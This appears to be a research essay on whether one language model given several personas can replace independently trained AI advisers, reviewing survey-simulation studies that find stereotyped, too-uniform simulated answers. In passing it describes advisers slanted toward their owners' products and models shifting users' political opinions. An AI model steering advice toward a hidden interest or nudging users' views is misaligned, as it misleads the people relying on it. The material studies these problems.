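# Persona prompting and sampled ensembles as substitutes for independently trained AI advisers

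## Why people consult several AI advisers, and how one model can play them all

An AI adviser is an AI system that a person consults for judgment or advice, whether about facts or about what ought to be done. Someone who distrusts a single answer can ask for several. They can put the question to separately trained models, which have different weights from different training runs and usually come from different companies. Or they can put it to one model many times, either in the same words or with an instruction to answer as a different kind of person each time. Either method produces a panel, a set of advisers answering the same question. Asking one model repeatedly is much cheaper, but it is unclear how much real difference of opinion it produces.

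An official in a health ministry might have to write a memo on whether the state should pay people who donate a kidney to a stranger. She wants advice from a utilitarian philosopher, a Kantian philosopher, a transplant surgeon, a health economist, and a low-paid worker who might take the money. Some of her questions are factual, such as whether payment would raise the number of transplants or lead unpaid donors to drop out, and how healthy paid donors are ten years later. Others are moral, above all whether the offer exploits poor people or whether forbidding it wrongs them. The five advisers could be one model given five different instructions, or five models from five companies.

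### What a second adviser is for

The official might want a second adviser for coverage, to raise considerations the first left out. A memo that discusses waiting lists and informed consent but never mentions what a donor does if her remaining kidney fails has a gap that a second adviser could fill. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) gives reason to expect such gaps. It compared the moral advice of language models with human judgments on detailed real-life dilemmas. The models matched people's judgments when people largely agreed, but missed much of the range of views when people disagreed. They also relied on a narrower set of values than the human respondents did. For coverage, the second adviser need not be reliable or independent, as long as it raises the missing consideration and the official can weigh that consideration herself.

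A check on mistakes asks for more, because the second adviser has to go wrong on different occasions from the first. The classical argument here is Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes: if voters are each right more often than chance, and their errors are unrelated, the majority becomes more reliable as voters join. Five independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question give a correct majority about 84% of the time. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, looked at the same vote from the side of the user, who sees only the verdicts. They imagine a patient's scan that one diagnostic system passes as unremarkable while another raises the possibility of cancer. For K advisers with accuracy p and error rate q = 1 − p, the probability that at least two votes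 fall on each side is

P = 1 − q^(K−1)(Kp + q) − p^(K−1)(Kq + p).

If five advisers are each right 70% of the time, the official should expect at least two on each side in about 44% of cases, even if their errors are independent. With twenty advisers at 90%, the majority is almost never wrong, but a split of at least two on each side still appears in about 61% of cases. When the advisers all agree, the official can't tell from their votes whether they are all right or all wrong. Five independent advisers at 70% would all be wrong on only about one question in 400, but advisers with correlated errors can all be wrong more often. Condorcet's jury theorem also requires that the question have a correct answer. It therefore applies to the effect of payment on transplant numbers, but whether it applies to exploitation depends on whether one thinks that question has a correct answer too.

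The last reason to consult several advisers is to avoid being steered. An adviser may have a slant, either because its owner has something to sell or because it picked one up in training without anyone intending it, and the official may want another adviser who doesn't share it. An adviser from a different company may still share it. CHAI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, cites quiz results that placed models from many developers on the same left-libertarian side. It also describes an early 2024 experiment in which conversations with several models shifted the opinions of people of all political orientations. A vote among five advisers usually overrules a random mistake by one of them, but not a slant that all five share.

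A panel can serve one of these purposes and fail another. A model answering as a health economist may well improve coverage by raising a concern that its answer as a surgeon omitted, that payment drives away unpaid donors. But if the model has the wrong figure for the size of that effect, it would give the same figure when answering as the surgeon.

### What proposals for plural advice expect

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, start from steering and make a virtue of it. In their example a doctor consults several medical models, each of which favours good treatment but also favours one company's drugs. Each drug has a single maker, so what one model gains by its bias the others lose. If every relevant company fields a model, the biases cancel and the average of the models' goals is the doctor's own goal. The general condition concerns utility functions,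 which assign a number to each action a in each state of the world y. Some weighted sum of the advisers' utilities Uᵢ, with no negative weights, must lie close to the user's utility u:

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y,

where c is a constant. No single adviser has to be close to the user.

Several guarantees follow from this. The simplest concerns a user who tries all the advisers and then uses only the one that serves her best. In equilibrium, she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned adviser. The proof is by contradiction. If she did worse than that, any adviser could get her to choose it by behaving as a perfectly aligned one would. In equilibrium none does, so each must like the existing outcome at least as well. But the weighted sum of the advisers' preferences is nearly her own preference, and she would gain more than 2ε from the change, so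 at least one adviser must prefer the change too, which is a contradiction.

This argument depends on the advisers being rivals. They belong to parties who gain or lose by what the user does, and each can undercut the others. Five roles played by one model are not rivals in that sense, because one company trained the model and has the same interests whichever role the user finds most convincing.

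The experiments that test the weighted-sum condition nevertheless relied mostly on one model given different prompts. Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score 1,000 moral scenarios under 100 rewordings of a prompt, then looked for the weighted combination of those scores that best matched a target. The best combination had about 52% less squared error than the best single rewording. On film ratings, where the target was the average human rating, the reduction was 71 to 75%, depending on the constraints on the weights. Rewordings of six ethical roles (a utilitarian, a deontologist, a virtue ethicist, a legal analyst, a social justice advocate and an "everyday intuitionist") gave similar results. So did nine separate models on American polling questions, where the targets were individual human respondents.

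The official would arguably be wrong to infer much about moral diversity from the first of these tests, because its "human" target was GPT-4.1-mini itself under the original wording.

 

The moral-scenario result therefore concerns how well some of a model's voices can reconstruct another. The user also needs good mixing weights, because a simple average did poorly, and on films it did worse than the best single voice. Collina and colleagues fitted their weights to answers they already had, but the official has no such record of her own settled views on kidneys. Collina and colleagues also describe their experiments as simple and stylised, and their theory assumes a user who draws correct inferences from everything the advisers tell her.

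Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose an automated moral parliament, whose delegates each combine three models, including one that generates answers and one that evaluates them. They stress that it would cost far less than a panel of human evaluators, so developers could run moral evaluations on more models and repeat them more often. They also hope it could restrain an AI that turns against its users, though presumably only if the delegates do not share the fault. *AI as IA* (2025) raises the possibility that people will consult different AI advisers for different goals, as they now consult human experts, and perhaps ask a moral adviser to help balance the results, in which case much would still depend on that one adviser.

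### How one model gives five answers

A language model generates text using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Given some text, the model uses its weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Because of this random selection, called sampling, the same model can give different answers to the same question.

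Temperature controls how often the model draws less likely words. Suppose that after the kidney question the probabilities for the first word of the answer are 0.6 for "No", 0.3 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "Perhaps". A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. When T is close to zero, the answer almost always begins with "No". Five draws at T = 1 would include at least two different first words about 92% of the time, which looks like disagreement among a panel of advisers, though every draw came from the same three probabilities. More draws would only give the official a better estimate of those probabilities.

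Several recent models ignore or restrict the temperature setting. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. An error message posted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows that one model rejects every value except the default of 1. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 accept a temperature only with reasoning switched off, according to documentation from Vstorm, a software company. Where the temperature can't be changed, users who want more variety than the default gives have to get it through the prompt.

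A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a described person, profession or school of thought. It is placed before the question, and the model predicts its answer from both. If θ is the model's weights, q the question, and r₁ and r₂ the roles of surgeon and economist, then the surgeon's answer is a draw from p_θ(answer | r₁, q) and the economist's is a draw from p_θ(answer | r₂, q). Only the role differs between the two. Separately trained models would instead produce draws from p_θ₁(answer | q), p_θ₂(answer | q) and so on, each with its own weights.

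A persona prompt can change a model's answers a great deal because it draws on an ability the model acquires in pre-training, when it learns to predict how documents continue. To continue a speech by a politician or a quarrel on a web forum, the model needs some representation of what those people believe and want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the pre-trained model to an author who has to understand the characters in a story.

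### The default character

Before developers release the bare predictor as an assistant, they put it through post-training, which is further training that adjusts the weights to make answers more helpful, more accurate and less harmful, and to give the assistant a default manner and default values. Marks and colleagues describe post-training as refining one character, the Assistant, out of the many the model can simulate, though they are unsure how complete this account is.

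In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default Assistant character inside three open models, from Google, Alibaba and Meta. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, asked each role 240 questions and averaged the model's internal activity over the answers. The roles differed most along a direction with bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end. They conclude that post-training moves a model towards this region but holds it there only loosely.

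Loose tethering helps the ministry's panel because it means a prompt can move the model. But an official would think first of professional roles, and Lu and colleagues observed that models typically took on roles such as lawyer or researcher while still identifying themselves as an AI. The panel's surgeon and economist may therefore be the Assistant using different vocabulary. This is a suspicion to test, since similar internal activity does not prove that two personas hold the same opinions.

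*Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that a model can adopt a character's voice without adopting its behaviour. The study induced villains such as Voldemort in several models and scored separately how fully a model spoke as the character and how far its behaviour on value-laden prompts moved towards harm. Many combinations scored high on voice and low on behaviour. When GPT-4.1 picked up the role from examples in its prompt, it introduced itself as Voldemort but politely refused to explain how a leader might silence journalists. Models also differed in how readily they took on a role. On a scale from 0 to 1, a short written instruction produced a depth of 0.96 in Llama-3.3-70B but only 0.35 in Claude Haiku 4.5. The behavioural score mostly measures refusals and misalignment, so it cannot show whether a Kantian persona and a utilitarian one would disagree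 on an ethical question.

### Ways to build a panel

The official's options, ordered by how much of the system changes from one adviser to the next, are these:

1. Resampling. She sends the same prompt five times, and only the random draws differ.
2. Rewording. She asks whether the state should "pay", "compensate" or "reward" donors, and the model starts from slightly different text.
3. Persona prompts. The text now describes five different people. Answers drawn from one model and then compared or combined, with or without such roles, form a sampled ensemble, and the one model behind all the voices is the underlying model.
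4. Fine-tuned variants. Further training writes each character into its own copy of the weights. *Open Character Training* (2025) did this for 11 personas on three small open models, starting from a hand-written constitution for each persona.
5. Several models from one developer. The weights come from different training runs, though data, methods and the intended character may be largely the same.
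6. Models from different developers. Here the most changes, and the models may still share much of their training text and many of their techniques.

The order describes what goes into a panel, but it does not guarantee that the answers grow more diverse at each step. Berczi and colleagues found that on GPT-4.1 a two-sentence instruction produced a character at least as deep as fine-tuning did. A commenter on their post doubted this, citing work in which trained characters held up much better under adversarial questioning than prompted ones did.

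### Why one model may seem enough

Convenience explains much of the appeal. Five roles need only one account and can share one prompt, and if the ministry has cleared only one system for confidential drafts, they are the only AI panel the official can have. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives another reason in *Don't think of LLMs as entities but as simulators*. He advises against asking a large language model what it thinks, because there is no "you" to ask and the question only calls up a personality implied by the statistics of its fine-tuning data. He suggests asking "What would be a good group of people to explore xyz?" and then what they would say.

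Karpathy's argument, extended further than he takes it, counts against using a panel of separate models. Pre-training text includes long arguments by surgeons, economists, Kantians and people short of money, but post-training makes a model answer as one careful professional by default. An official who asks five companies' models for their views may therefore hear from five careful professionals, while one who asks a single model to answer as five different people has at least a chance of getting the other opinions it learned in pre-training. The political lean that CHAI describes across developers is consistent with this.

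The argument is most persuasive for coverage, because a consideration is useful wherever it comes from. It is weaker for error and steering, because the simulated economist and the simulated surgeon run on the same weights, and the developer who shaped the model's default persona may also have shaped how it portrays everyone else. Even for coverage, the argument assumes that a model told to answer as a low-paid worker produces what low-paid workers would say, including their disagreements with one another. Surveys of real people can be used to check this assumption.

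## Simulated survey respondents vary less than real ones

Opinion surveys make a good test of persona prompts, because they record what thousands of real people answered and who those people were. A researcher can have a model play each respondent and see how close the simulated answers come. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Take one real respondent and copy out their profile, which typically includes age, sex, race, education, income and party.
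2. Turn the profile into a persona prompt, such as "You are a 52-year-old divorced white man with a high school diploma".
3. Add the survey question and record the model's answer.
4. Repeat this for every respondent, which can mean thousands of personas, sometimes with several draws for each.
5. Compare the two sets of answers: their averages, how widely they spread, and how they change with age, party and the rest of the profile.

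The simulated people have exactly the same profiles as the real ones, so a good simulation should produce the same distribution of answers, both overall and within each group, even if individual answers differ.

### The first silicon samples

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced this method and called the results silicon samples. They wrote a first-person backstory for each respondent in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. They then measured how likely GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with no post-training as an assistant, was to complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for" with each candidate's name. They counted a Republican vote if the Republican's probability was above one half.

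For 2016, GPT-3's average probability of a Trump vote was 43%, while 48% of the real respondents reported one. For 2020, the figures were 47% and 41%. The correlation between individuals' simulated and real votes was 0.90 in 2012, 0.92 in 2016 and 0.94 in 2020, and it stayed high within most subgroups. The exception was people who lean towards neither party, for whom it fell to 0.02 in 2020. In another test, GPT-3 listed four words to describe each party's supporters. Human judges thought a person had written 61.2% of its lists, and 61.7% of the lists that people had written. Argyle and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 contains many distributions of opinion, and that prompting it with the right backstory selects the one that matches a real subgroup.

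However, the vote test could not have shown that overall variance was too low. With only two possible answers, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of people giving the first answer, so a model that gets the share right also gets the overall variance right.

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) uses a question that allows a wider range of answers. The ANES asks respondents to rate social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Bisbee and colleagues built personas of 7,530 respondents from 2016 and 2020, using details such as party, ideology and interest in politics, and collected 30 sets of ratings for each from ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo. They considered this an easy test because the survey is well known, its subject is American politics, and the model's training data covers both years.

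The simulated averages were reasonably close to the human ones. Each was within one human standard deviation of the real average, which is a loose standard, and the groups kept roughly the same order from coldest to warmest. But the simulated ratings were on average only 40% as variable as the human ones, according to the *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024). Bisbee and colleagues measured the spread using a single draw per person, so it was not artificially narrowed by averaging the 30 draws.

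They calculated how this could mislead a researcher planning a survey. Suppose she suspects that the gap between partisans' warmth towards their own party and towards the other one has grown since 2012, and uses simulated data to decide how many partisans to interview. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, she would need 16 people according to the ChatGPT figures and 129 according to the real ones. The required number is proportional to the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the change. ChatGPT overstated the change, at 12.5 points instead of 7.8, and understated the standard deviation, at 16.1 instead of 31.4. The smaller standard deviation alone would cut the estimate to about a quarter.

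The simulated answers also misrepresented how opinions relate to people's characteristics. Bisbee and colleagues ran the same regressions on both sets of answers, predicting each rating from the respondent's age, race, income, party and so on. Of the coefficients, 48% differed significantly between the simulated and human data, and 32% of those (about 15% of all coefficients) had the opposite sign. For example, older people in the 2020 survey felt, if anything, slightly warmer towards the Democratic Party than otherwise similar younger people, but simulated older people rated it more coldly than simulated younger people did. Older Americans are more often conservative, and ChatGPT seems to have reproduced that association without separating age from ideology.

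The results also changed when OpenAI updated the model. Bisbee and colleagues ran one simple prompt in April 2023 and again in July, with the same personas and question. By July the coldest ratings had risen and the warmest had fallen somewhat.

### What newer models do

More recent models still show too little variety. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tested three of them on American political surveys, with personas that included party and ideology. They compared the standard deviation of the personas' answers within each party with that of real respondents. The ratio was 0.83 to 0.91 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, depending on the survey, 0.56 to 0.63 for Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and 0.41 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, which they tested on only one survey. GPT-6.1-Sol's personas therefore had about a sixth of the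 human variance within a party.

GPT-6.1-Sol may look worse here than it would under equal conditions, because it answered all of a persona's questions in one reply at low reasoning effort, while the other two models answered each question separately. Three models are also too few to show that stronger models do worse, but the results give some reason to doubt that the problem will disappear as models improve.

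A larger audit of 37 models, *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), trained classifiers to tell real respondents from simulated ones by their answers. A classifier scores 0.5 if it guesses and 1 if it separates the two groups perfectly. The median score was 0.992, and the lowest was 0.966. Argyle and colleagues' judges had failed at a similar task, but they saw a list of four words at a time, while a classifier can use the pattern across a whole questionnaire. The classifiers could use any difference between real and simulated answers, so the scores don't show how much of the problem is that simulated answers vary too little.

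Simulated samples can still be useful for estimating averages. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulations predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. Someone who only wants to know which of two messages will be more popular may not need a realistic spread of answers, but the health ministry's official needs one because she is consulting a panel to find out where people disagree.

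### Spread within groups and between them

A sample's overall spread can hide how badly its groups are simulated. The law of total variance separates the two parts. If Y is a person's answer and G is the group they belong to, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | G)] + Var(E[Y | G]).

The first term on the right is the average variance within groups, or how much people differ from others in their own group. The second is the variance between the group means.

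Suppose the official asks equal numbers of low-paid workers and well-paid professionals whether the state should pay kidney donors. They answer on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour). She then has a model simulate the same people. The figures below are invented.

| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Mean for low-paid workers | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Mean for professionals | 3.2 | 4.0 |
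| Standard deviation within each group | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Variance within groups | 1.44 | 0.16 |
| Variance between group means | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Total variance | 1.48 | 1.16 |
| Share of variance between groups | 2.7% | 86% |

Among the real people, each group's mean is 0.2 from the overall mean of 3, so the variance between groups is 0.2² = 0.04. In the simulation, each group's mean is 1 from the overall mean, so the variance between groups is 1. The total variance is smaller in the simulation, even though the groups are further apart, because answers within each group barely vary.

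An official who checked only the overall figures could easily miss this. Both samples average exactly 3, and the overall standard deviation falls only from 1.22 to 1.08. If the simulated standard deviation within groups had been 0.69 instead of 0.4, the total variance would have matched the human figure, with about two thirds of it between the groups. Simulated groups often differ more from each other than real ones do, but a sample can lose variety within groups even when they don't.

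Her panel would miss some opinions because the simulation loses variation within groups. If the real answers roughly follow a bell curve, about 28% of the low-paid workers would choose 4 or 5. Five of them picked at random would include at least one supporter of payment about 81% of the time. In the simulation, fewer than one low-paid worker in ten thousand would be a supporter. She could ask the persona many times without learning that a sizeable minority of low-paid workers want payment to be offered.

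### Why the variety within groups disappears

A person's demographic profile is a weak predictor of their opinions. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, used regressions to test how much judges' recorded characteristics explained the variation in their ratings across ten datasets. The judges had rated short texts, for example on how toxic a post was or how polite an email was. These characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation in nine datasets and 10.6% in the other. Several datasets included judges' attitudes as well as their demographics, so even a fuller profile than usual often predicted little. These simple regressions ignored interactions between characteristics, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

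By contrast, when Hu and Collier ran the same kind of analysis on presidential vote choice in the 2012 ANES, with attitudes and behaviour included, they could account for 72% of the variation. They also found that persona prompts improved a model's predictions most on questions where the profile mattered most to real people. Argyle and colleagues had therefore tested GPT-3 on an unusually favourable question. Many other political opinions are much harder to predict. In the American survey data used in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), for example, people's political leaning accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks.

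The profiles therefore leave out most of what makes two low-paid workers disagree about kidney payments. One may have a sister on dialysis, and the other may have had a bad time in hospital. The model is given only the profile, so any further variety in its answers must come from random sampling.

Sampling a model repeatedly could in principle reproduce the variation within a group. If 28% of low-paid workers favour payment, the model would need to give a favourable answer a probability of 0.28. In practice, the probabilities tend to concentrate around one answer. When Bisbee and colleagues drew 30 ratings for a single persona, the middle 80% of them usually covered only 10 to 20 points of the 100-point thermometer. Post-training may contribute, since it pushes a model towards giving one good answer. Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, which had no such training, but they asked different questions,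 so comparing the two studies does not show whether post-training reduces variation.

Predicting individuals also conflicts with reproducing a population. If 72% of a group oppose payment, a model that answers "against" for every member will be right 72% of the time, while a model that draws answers at random in the correct proportions will match the real person only 0.72² + 0.28², or about 60%, of the time. Judging simulations by how many individuals they get right therefore favors those that leave out the minority's answers.

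Chen and colleagues compared models with a table that returns the most common answer among real people with a given profile. On American social attitudes, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models at best matched the table. On questions from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the study's non-AI baseline. It seems that the answer a model usually gives for a profile is often not even the most common one among people who fit that profile.

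### Raising the temperature adds noise

There is limited room to make the draws more varied by raising the temperature. Bisbee and colleagues found the spread too small with ChatGPT at a temperature of 1. Lower settings made it smaller still, while higher ones produced gibberish or answers in the wrong format. Some newer models, as noted earlier, do not let users change the temperature.

Even when a higher temperature gives the right amount of spread, it does so by making each persona inconsistent rather than by making personas differ from one another. Suppose one low-paid worker opposes paying donors and always answers 2, while another supports it and always answers 4. Two personas that each answer 2 half the time and 4 half the time would produce the same average and variance over many surveys, but neither would hold a stable view. If the official asks a persona why it favours payment and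 then repeats the original question, it may answer that it is against.

The law of total variance describes this case too, with individual people in place of groups. Bang and colleagues use it to define reliability, which is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between people:

reliability = variance between people's average answers ÷ (variance between people's average answers + average variance within a person).

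The two workers have a reliability of 1, and the two personas have a reliability of 0. Raising the temperature mainly increases the variance within a person.

Most of the variation in real people's survey answers appears to be stable. *Plausible but Not Valid* reports a test-retest reliability of 0.78 for human respondents, pooled from published studies. Real people do sometimes change their answers, and some of the variation in any survey comes from carelessness or misread questions, which a simulation might do well to leave out.

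Bang and colleagues compared personas with people on this measure using a study in which 622 Americans answered 14 political questions, and most of the participants answered again ten days later. They read the probability that a model gave to each answer option and flattened those probabilities directly, which avoids the gibberish. They also adjusted every method's answers to match the overall answers of each party's members in a separate half of the human sample, so the methods differed mainly in how opinions correlated with one another and how stable they were.

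On Qwen, plain demographic personas were only 52% as reliable as human respondents, and raising the temperature reduced this to 34%. Other common ways of adding variety, such as telling the model that real people hold mixed views or giving it a life story, left reliability between 33% and 59% of the human level. When real respondents answered a second time, 8.1% of their answers had moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint. For simulated respondents, the figure was 14.9 to 18.1%, depending on the method. A researcher who simulated the same public twice would therefore see about twice as much change of opinion as really occurs, even though nothing had happened between the two simulations.

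Gemma's answers, by contrast, were so concentrated that most of its personas changed sides less often than people do. Raising the temperature lowered reliability only from 98% to 90% of the human level, but it barely increased variety. Answers to questions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' care, remained nearly twice as strongly correlated as they are among real people.

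Bang and colleagues also tried the opposite adjustment on Qwen, sharpening the probabilities until each persona answered about as consistently as a real person. Personas from the same party then converged on the same answers, and the correlations between opinions fitted the human data worse than before. Their remedy is to give each persona its own fixed traits, including issues on which it disagrees with its party, so that personas with the same profile disagree and keep disagreeing when asked again.

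## Simulated groups differ more than real ones

Simulated people with the same profile agree too much with one another, and they often disagree too much with simulated people who have a different profile. For example, in the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, the share of people with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven categories of political views. When Chen and colleagues had language models answer instead, political views explained up to about 67% of the variation in answers, compared with 1.5% among real people.

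### The stereotyping index

Chen and colleagues tested their four models on 10 questions from the GSS and 16 from the World Values Survey. Some prompts asked for a respondent's answer, and others asked for the probability of each possible answer.

No model beat the table of most common answers, which got 58.9% of the American answers right. Llama 8B, the smallest model, scored about 50%, and the other three scored between 56% and 59%. On the World Values Survey, where many questions use a ten-point scale, the table was right about 39% of the time and no model exceeded 28%. Giving partial credit for near misses did not put the models ahead.

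The table knows nothing about individuals beyond their profile, so the models' failure to beat it suggests that they had nothing to add about individuals either. The stereotyping index measures a different fault, which is tying people's answers too closely to their group. It uses the share of variance between groups, as in the kidney table, which statisticians call η² (eta squared):

stereotyping index = η² in the model's answers − η² in people's answers

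An index of zero means that group membership predicts a simulated person's answer as well as it predicts a real person's. The index reached about 0.65 for confidence in banks. On whether men should earn the money while women look after the home, political views explained about 10% of the variation in real answers and 60 to 69% of the variation in simulated answers.

Most results were much less extreme. The median index across questions and characteristics was between 0.03 and 0.10 on the GSS. On the World Values Survey it was between 0.03 and 0.14, excluding one combination of model and prompt whose output was mostly unusable. Some of this excess may be noise. The human figures come from the full surveys, but each model answered for only about 100 respondents per question, and small samples push η² up. With seven groups and 100 people, η² averages about 6% even if group and answer are unrelated.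 Sample size could therefore explain part of a small index, but not a figure of 67%.

Larger models stereotyped more. When prompted for probabilities, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a median index of 0.10 on both surveys, compared with 0.06 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. When prompted for a single answer to the World Values Survey questions, Llama 70B had an index of 0.14 and Llama 8B had 0.03.

### Flattened and exaggerated at once

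Because η² is a ratio, the index can rise when the simulation moves group averages apart or when it loses variety within groups. A high index alone doesn't show which has happened. In the invented kidney survey, group membership explained 2.7% of the variance among real people and 86% in the simulation, which gives an index of about 0.83. Group membership would have explained 20% of the simulated variance if the simulation had kept the real group averages and only lost variety within groups, and 41% if it had kept the real variety and only moved the averages apart.

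Chen and colleagues therefore also measured the gaps directly. For each question, they calculated the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale, then subtracted the lowest share from the highest. Claude Sonnet's typical gap was 2.3 times the human one on the GSS and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. On a question about whether the government or people themselves should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, the gap between education levels was less than 5 percentage points among real people and 74 among simulated people. The model also got the most extreme group wrong in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. The multiples of 2.3 and 2.5 are probably somewhat too high, since the difference between the highest and lowest of several small groups tends to be large by chance.

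Bang and colleagues compared Democrats with Republicans in American political surveys. Their evidence is firmer because they simulated every respondent in their test sample and also checked how much the party gap varied between two samples of real people. It varied by 9% at most. Each figure below is the simulated value divided by the human value, and the ranges for the first two models cover three surveys.

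| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the parties | 1.4–1.8 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.2 |
| Standard deviation within a party | 0.83–0.91 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance explained by party | 2.5–3.2 | 3.2–4.3 | 7.6 |

In every case the parties moved apart while their members became more alike. Simulated Republicans, for example, are too similar to each other and too different from simulated Democrats. Researchers have described simulated groups as both flattened and exaggerated. Both descriptions can be true of the same simulation, because "flattened" usually refers to the spread of opinion within a group and "exaggerated" to the gap between groups.

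### When the gaps shrink instead

Models sometimes understate the differences between groups. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, gave eleven open models the profiles of real Americans, along with eight of each person's earlier answers, and asked how each person would answer other questions. The typical simulated difference between groups was only about a fifth of the real one. In the real data, for example, Catholics were 34 percentage points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income. Seven of the eleven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say this. The models reproduced 76% of the differences between groups in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of the differences in attitudes.

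This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, but part of the conflict arises because the studies counted different gaps. *Necessary for What?* looked only at pairs of groups whose real answers differed by at least 5 percentage points, so it left out cases where a model's answers show a division that barely exists among people.

*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the results. It uses 15 Pew Research Center surveys to measure how far each identity moves a group's answers from the general public's, expressed as the share of the group who would have to change their answers to match the public. For gender, this share was 3.9% among real people and 7.4% in GPT-4o-mini's simulations. For party, it rose from 7.1% to 13.0%. It stayed at 8.0% for race and barely changed for religion, from 8.8% to 9.3%. The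 model therefore exaggerated the weaker influences on opinion but kept the two strongest about the same size, at least on average. It also missed some large differences. On a question about job worries, 23% of Hispanic respondents would have had to change their answers to match the public, but the simulated Hispanic respondents answered exactly like the simulated public.

Some of the conflict remains, because Bang and colleagues found inflated party gaps in open models similar in size to some of those in *Necessary for What?*. The difference may come from the questions or from how each study extracted the models' answers. The earlier answers that Wang, Shan and Ku put in the prompt do not seem to be responsible, because the models reproduced about as many group differences from the profile alone.

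The researchers also tested where the simulated differences come from by pairing each person's earlier answers with someone else's profile. Among real people, those earning at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account than those earning $30,000 to $50,000. The simulated difference was 51 points when the researchers sorted the predictions by the income stated in the prompt, but 2 points when they sorted the same predictions by the actual incomes of the people who had given the answers. The models had relied almost entirely on the stated income, even though the prompt also contained eight answers from the person they were supposed to simulate.

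### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

An adviser usually writes a paragraph instead of choosing a number, so a survey cannot capture everything that a persona gets wrong. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) presents a method for detecting caricature in longer answers. It counts an answer as a caricature if the answer can be distinguished from one given with no particular persona, which the paper calls individuation, and also exaggerates the features that distinguish the persona. Both conditions are required, so a persona can change an answer without making it a caricature.

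Their method has three steps:

1. Generate two sets of reference answers. One is about the topic but comes from an unspecified "person". The other comes from the persona but has no set topic.
2. Train a classifier to separate the persona's answers on the topic from the unspecified person's answers. If it can't, there is no caricature.
3. Find the words that distinguish the two reference sets, and use them to define a scale running from the topic to the persona. An answer scores 0 if it sits where the unspecified person's answers do, and 1 if it sits where the persona's answers do when there is no topic.

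A high score therefore means the answer is mostly about being that kind of person. When GPT-4 answered as a nonbinary person about computers and electronics, for example, it focused on identity-related issues. Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas and found the highest scores for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas in simulated forum posts. General topics such as health produced more caricature than specific questions did. The test can miss stereotypes. The female persona scored low even though one of GPT-4's posts as a woman praised a new vacuum cleaner. The test also compares a model only with itself, so it can't show whether real members of a group would talk about their identity just as much.

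In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe themselves as members of various groups, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They looked for words that appeared significantly more often for one group than for white people or men, the groups that English-language text tends to treat as the default. For Black and white personas, they also compared the models' descriptions with ones people had written in response to the same prompts. The models used more words from published lists of racial stereotypes than the human writers did. The stereotypes in the models' descriptions were almost all flattering, such as "tall" and "athletic" for Black people, while the human writers used a wider range of words from the lists. Counting listed words is a crude measure, since GPT-3.5 used more words from the Black stereotype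 list when describing white people than when describing Black people.

### Who the persona sounds like

A persona might also sound like an outsider's impression of a group. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this with 3,200 people and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, 100 members answered questions as themselves, and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered the same questions in the role of a member.

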